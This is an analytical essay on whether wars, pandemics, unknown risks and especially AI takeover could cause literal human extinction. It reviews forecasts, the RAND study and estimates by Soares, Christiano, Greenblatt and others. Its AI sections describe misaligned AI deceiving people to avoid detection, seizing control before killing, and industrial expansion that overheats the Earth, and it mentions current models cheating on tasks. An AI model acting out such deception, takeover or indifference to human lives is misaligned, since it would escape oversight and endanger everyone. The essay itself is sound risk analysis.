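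To cause extinction, mirror bacteria would have to find enough food in nature, which is uncertain because many nutrients come in the "wrong" form for them. They would also have to be deadly to nearly everyone, spread to remote islands, and resist whatever drugs people developed. Survivors would have to be unable to live and grow food in sealed buildings. Any of these conditions could fail. But they are far from independent, because most of them depend on the same unusual biology, so mirror bacteria alone could destroy every group of survivors.

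### Sceptics and forecasters

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, said on Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, in the episode *David Thorstad*, that he does not think existential risk is very high. He has argued at length on his blog, *Reflective Altruism*, that the evidence for an existential threat from biology is thin. He thinks effective altruists were right to warn about pandemics before COVID-19, but he disagrees with them about how much prevention is worth. If a pandemic might kill 10 million people but would not end humanity, he thinks preventing malaria could be a better use of money.

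The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 allows a more direct test of how people see the gap between catastrophe and extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, and 80 experts to estimate the chances of both by 2100. A catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. These were the median answers, with specialists in each subject supplying the expert figures for single causes:

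| Cause | Superforecasters: catastrophe | Superforecasters: extinction | Experts: catastrophe | Experts: extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.07% | 8% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 3% | 1% |
| AI | 2.1% | 0.38% | 12% | 3% |
| All causes | 9% | 1% | 20% | 6% |

For nuclear war, the superforecasters' figure for extinction is about a fiftieth of their figure for catastrophe, close to Ord's 2% chance that a full-scale war would end humanity's potential. For AI it is about a sixth. (These are ratios of medians, so they only roughly describe what any one person believed.)

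The two groups disagree most sharply about engineered pathogens. The experts' figure for catastrophe is about four times as high as the superforecasters', but their figure for extinction is 100 times as high. Much of the dispute is therefore about premise 3, whether a catastrophic pandemic would go on to reach everyone.

The tournament counted any fall in the population below 5,000 as extinction. That threshold matches Traill's standard, but it is five to 50 times Rodriguez's MVP and about ten times the estimated number of Māori founders. Humanity would count as extinct with 3,000 people left, even though they might recover. The forecasters' probability of actual extinction should therefore be somewhat lower than these figures.

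Forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions does not settle whose estimates of the long-term risks are right. When the institute scored the tournament's short-range questions in 2025, experts and superforecasters did about equally well, and the more accurate forecasters were neither more nor less worried about the long-term risks. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI. In a newer survey from 2025, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached certain levels of skill in biology. That is a big increase in a serious danger, but 100,000 deaths is about one person in 80,000, so the forecast is almost no evidence about the risk of extinction.

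### Dangers nobody has thought of

A commenter on the post about non-AI threats objected that its author was really arguing "I can't think of how this could kill everyone, therefore it's extremely unlikely", and asked whether the author had heard of mirror biology. The author agreed that the post should have mentioned it, but still thought the risk was low because many people were working on it. The author had also allowed that unknown risks might be as high as 10%, a thousand times the post's ceiling for known ones, so anyone who accepts both numbers should worry almost entirely about unknown risks.

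Ord makes a similar point with nuclear winter, which nobody suggested until about 38 years after the first nuclear weapons were built. Scientists noticed the possibility partly because they were studying dust storms on Mars. Ord thinks it was reasonable to fear in 1950 that nuclear war might end humanity, even though nobody had yet found the most plausible way it could.

Nuclear winter is a weaker example of experts overlooking an extinction risk than it seems. It shows that they can miss a way to kill billions, but most specialists today think some people would survive it. Mirror bacteria are a better example, though scientists spotted that danger before anyone could create the bacteria.

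There is good evidence that the unknown risk from natural dangers is small. Humans have been around for about 2,000 centuries. If the risk of extinction had been 1% per century, the chance of lasting that long would have been about 2 in a billion. Ord concludes that the natural risk, including from dangers nobody has discovered, is probably below 1 in 2,000 per century. New technology has no comparable record, because two or three centuries of industry are too few to rule out even a very high risk.

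People who think of a dangerous possibility in biology also have good reason not to publish it. Ord says he held back quite a lot when writing about pandemics. The lack of a published route to extinction is therefore weaker evidence that none exists in biology than it is in, say, the study of asteroids. But Ord also says that outsiders can't simply trust anyone who claims to have seen something frightening, and an unpublished argument could as easily be weak as strong.

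The objection justifies keeping some probability for unknown risks, and it makes 0.01% for all non-AI risks look far too confident, but it doesn't establish how much to keep. Ord's figure of 1 in 30 for unforeseen risks is over 30 times his figure for nuclear war, and MichaelA was surprised that it was so high. Ord's figure also includes outcomes in which people survive. To cause extinction, an unknown danger would have to reach the islands and bunkers and outlast the food, just as a known one would, and most surprises, even very bad ones, would not do that.

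## Why AI takeover is often treated as an exception

Many people who accept the minimum viable population argument for wars and pandemics still think AI could end the species. One of them is Hutchinson (2026). In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, she writes that natural disasters are unlikely to wipe everyone out, but that a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with what its makers intended, might kill people on purpose if they were in its way.

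Deliberate killing is only one reason for the exception. An AI could also make the Earth uninhabitable while pursuing some other goal, or take permanent control and leave people alive.

### Pursuit, industry and lost control

Unlike a virus, an AI might search for the people it missed, and if it had already taken control of the world, it could keep searching for centuries. The same AI would then threaten every group of survivors, and people in a refuge could not count on outlasting it.

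An AI would still need a reason to kill everyone. Some forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament argued that this would be extremely hard to organise. They thought an AI would gain little by hunting down millions of people in remote places who posed no threat to it.

AISafety.info, a volunteer-run site about AI risk, argues in *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* that the side effects of an AI's activities could kill any survivors. An AI with uncontested control could expand its industry exponentially, cover the land with factories and power plants, or capture most of the sun's energy. A rough calculation, not taken from AISafety.info, illustrates how fast the Earth could heat up. Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If an AI economy started at today's energy use and doubled it every year, its waste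 heat would match the absorbed sunlight in about 13 years, and the average temperature would by then have risen by roughly 50°C. This assumes that the energy comes from nuclear fusion or from space, because solar panels on the ground add little heat. No refuge that depended on the natural environment would survive such warming, even if the AI had no wish to kill anyone.

The last reason is that people might survive but permanently lose control to AI. Ord's estimate of the risk from AI includes such outcomes, and the minimum viable population doesn't affect them.

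### RAND's search for a route to extinction

The most serious attempt to apply the survival argument to AI is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of the RAND Corporation. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the reasoning was that people are "too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed". He thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. The team left out collapses short of extinction, and asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

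They examined three threats and reached a different verdict on each:

- **Nuclear war.** They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads would be too few to hit everyone directly or irradiate all the usable farmland.
- **Engineered disease.** They could not establish that this was a likely route to extinction, but could not rule it out either. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves, so the AI would have to reach them by other means.
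- **Deliberate heating of the planet.** They thought ordinary climate change would leave somewhere to live, if only near the poles. Much stronger greenhouse gases could remove even that, and they judged this a true extinction threat. But they could not see clearly what AI would add to it.

The team also concluded that an AI would need four capabilities to cause extinction: adopting that goal, gaining control of key physical systems, running without human maintainers, and persuading or deceiving people well enough to avoid detection. Vermeer says the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing, though he thinks someone could plausibly build an AI that had them all, perhaps by accident.

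RAND came close to rejecting its hypothesis. According to passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team called the heating scenario "a potential falsification of our hypothesis". They also warned that an attacker might combine methods, and that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next disaster. The study is good evidence that extermination would be difficult, but it gives no probability, and the word "conclusively" in its hypothesis sets a high standard of proof.

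The first of the four capabilities, the objective of causing extinction, is a motive. Vermeer says none of the scenarios could happen by accident, which is fair for the three threats his team chose, since all of them are more or less weapons. But an AI that overheated the Earth with its factories would not need that objective.

### Control may come first

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that works on extinction risks, replied that RAND had given no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to these three methods. It also thought RAND should have considered what an AI would need to do to take control, because conquerors rarely kill everyone they want to rule. In 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01% of the country's 9 million people. An AI that took control in a similar way could cause extinction later,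 by any method and over any length of time.

The Dutch example understates the force a takeover requires. The Dutch army had already been fighting for four days, and Germany had soldiers to occupy the country. An AI would need some equivalent, such as robots or human allies. But even if the true share of people killed were 100 times higher, it would still be only about 1%. And foreign armies ended the occupation by driving the Germans out, whereas a worldwide takeover would leave no foreign armies to do so.

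One commenter defended RAND, saying that even a very clever AI would have a limited set of tools and that critics ought to describe a concrete plan. That is a reasonable demand of anyone who thinks killing 8 billion people would be easy. It is a weaker reply to the Observatory's point, because most of the obstacles RAND identified apply to an AI that has not yet taken control. An AI already in control would not need to hide or seize physical systems. It could take its time over isolated communities and make people maintain its machines until it had replacements. RAND's list would then mainly leave open whether the AI wanted everyone dead, or cared whether they lived.

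### Would an indifferent AI kill everyone?

Nate Soares, co-author with Eliezer Yudkowsky of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), thinks an AI's indifference to humans would be enough to cause their extinction. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he argues that an AI could use the energy in plants and animals to carry out its plans a little faster. There is far more energy elsewhere in the solar system, but the AI could take both. If it enclosed the sun to collect its power, the Earth would freeze. People who had built one superintelligence might also build a rival, and killing them could be easier than watching them forever. Soares compares humans to horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the invention of the car and which are still around because some people like them.

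Survival would then depend on the AI liking people, and Soares thinks that making an AI care even slightly is almost as hard as fully aligning it with human values. He said more mildly on the Clearer Thinking podcast that if AIs do not care about us at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied under Soares's post that killing people would gain an AI very little, by his guess between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources. Keeping the Earth livable might delay its expansion by about a month. With so little to gain, even a very weak preference for human survival could determine whether people live, though so could a very weak preference for human deaths. He also thinks an advanced AI civilization could protect itself from human rivals using less than a trillionth of its resources.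 For comparison, a trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100, and people spend far more than that protecting animals they will never see.

MacAskill made a similar case in May 2026, in the comments on Hutchinson's post. He estimates that present civilization uses about one part in 10 trillion of the solar system's resources, and keeping the species alive would take only a small fraction of that. A few AIs might keep some people alive out of concern, nostalgia or scientific curiosity, to honour promises made during the takeover, or in the hope that a distant civilization would reward them.

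Even if sparing humans took little time and few resources, an AI would do it only if it had some reason to and no urgent reason not to. Christiano thinks the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover is conflict between AIs, because a delay of a few days that would hardly matter to a whole civilization could lose one side a war. A weaker AI might kill people because it could not control them in any other way. An AI that cared only about turning as much matter as possible into something else would have no reason to spare human bodies, however few atoms they contain.

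Soares's claim is also narrower than the title of his book suggests. He says in the thread that the post covers only a completely indifferent AI, and that this is not enough to show that everyone will probably die. He is not highly confident that humanity would have no future, and mentions a possible small one in an "alien zoo". He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but he expects such an AI to replace people with a version it liked better, which he counts as death. He and Christiano therefore disagree partly about what it means for humans to survive.

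Existing AI provides some evidence about motives. Hutchinson notes that AI models understand human intentions much better than people expected a decade ago, and that when they go wrong, their goals are often intelligible, as when a model cheats to complete a task. This makes a completely alien mind less likely. But an AI could understand people very well and still not care whether they lived.

### How many people would die in a takeover

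The most detailed estimate comes from Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. If misaligned AIs seize effectively all power, he thinks there is about a 25% chance that everyone dies, and he expects about 50% of people to die on average. He calls the post "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic. His estimate has these parts:

| Cause of death | Chance of mass death | Chance of extinction |
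|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| An AI that actively wants to kill people | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | No figure, but about 25% of people die on average | 5% |
| All causes | No figure, but about 50% of people die on average | About 25% |

To estimate the chance that industrial expansion after an AI takeover causes mass death, Greenblatt starts with an 85% chance that the AI has at least a slight motive to keep people alive. He then allows a 20% chance that a slight motive is not enough, because the AI is impatient, is racing against others, or never acts on it. This leaves people protected in about 70% of takeovers, so the chance of mass death is about 30%. He lowers that to 25% because the motive might be strong or the AI might not want to expand quickly.

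The 50% figure for deaths combines two groups of cases. Everyone dies in 25% of takeovers. In the other 75%, about 35% of people die on average, which adds roughly another 25 percentage points.

The survival argument still seems to have some force when applied to deaths from the takeover itself. Greenblatt expects a takeover to kill a quarter of humanity on average but gives only a 5% chance that it kills everyone, and an AI can break human resistance without finding every group of survivors. The argument has less force for industrial expansion, because Greenblatt thinks 60% of the cases in which it causes mass death would end in extinction.

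Greenblatt counts a takeover as causing extinction only if everyone dies because of it within 300 years. His definition of death includes an AI changing people's minds so drastically, without their consent, that they become someone else, but it excludes people choosing to have their brains copied into computers. Even if some people survived, an AI with only a slight interest in them might boil the oceans and keep a few in a shelter. There might be more of them than any minimum viable population, but the AI would decide whether they lived.

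The result depends heavily on Greenblatt's estimate of an 85% chance that an AI would care even a little. One reader of the post put that chance at no more than 10–15%, mostly because of possible trade with aliens. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the chance that a slight motive fails to protect people rises from about 30% to about 90%. Nobody has a good way to measure how likely an AI is to care, so the disagreement is likely to last.

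John Clark Levin expects far more deaths, with a takeover killing about 89% of humanity on average. He thinks intermediate death tolls are unlikely because people would fight back if an AI were boiling the oceans, and the AI would then either lose or exterminate them. He also argues that defences such as hospitals and armies hold for a while and then fail all at once. He compares a takeover to plane crashes, which mostly kill either nobody or everybody.

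The comparison with planes is weak because passengers are all in one place, while the whole survival argument relies on humanity being spread out. Levin's point about resistance is better, though a powerful enough AI could probably disarm people without killing them.

His 89% also seems to depend on how he defines takeover. Across all outcomes of superintelligence, he gives a 29% chance that everyone dies or only a tiny number survive in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. If takeover means only the first two outcomes, and the second kills half of humanity on average, the expected share of deaths is (29 + 4)/37, or 89%. That definition would exclude takeovers that kill fewer than 1% of people. The 29% is not an estimate of extinction alone, because it includes the zoo-like outcomes.

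MacAskill thinks such bloodless takeovers are the most likely kind. He expects people would feel "pretty fine" about losing power in most cases. If AI disempowers humanity, he puts the chance that the species continues past 2100 at more than 50%, and "maybe" at 80% or more. This is close to the 75% chance of survival that Greenblatt's figures imply, but the two estimates cover different periods. Humanity could easily last from a takeover in 2060 until 2100 and then die out well within Greenblatt's 300 years.

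MacAskill concludes that AI safety is mostly about who guides the future. Greenblatt agrees that the number of deaths should not change priorities much, since humanity would lose control in any case. On that view, someone could fully accept the survival argument as applied to AI and still consider takeover one of the worst possible outcomes.

### Surveys that combine extinction with disempowerment

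People often quote a single number, called p(doom), for the chance that AI causes a disaster of this kind. As Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out, some people who give a p(doom) mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control. Formal surveys can also combine extinction with other outcomes. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

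In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a gathering of people who work on AI safety and other existential risks, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The 59 people who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%, with individual answers from 5% to 95%. Because the question combined two outcomes, these figures do not show how likely respondents thought extinction alone was. Most respondents had presumably come because they already took these risks seriously, so the figures are also weak evidence of what experts in general believe.

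One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another thought full extinction "fairly hard". A third would not count an outcome as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on the future, even if no humans like those of today were left alive. Someone who gives extinction a 20% chance and disempowerment without extinction 5% would give the same combined answer, 25%, as someone who gives them 2% and 23%. The first person might lower their answer a lot because of the minimum viable population argument, but it could hardly change the second person's.

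If the entire median 25% came from AI takeover, the chance of extinction would be about 6% using Greenblatt's estimate, but close to 25% if nearly every takeover ended in extinction.

Some high estimates do not come from confusing takeover with extinction. According to *Will AI kill us all* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of human extinction at about 50%, without giving a date. If that risk comes mainly from AI takeover, his estimate is incompatible with Greenblatt's, under which even a certain takeover would bring only a 25% chance of extinction. Anyone who puts the risk of extinction from AI takeover at 50% must think a takeover would have at least a 50% chance of killing everyone.
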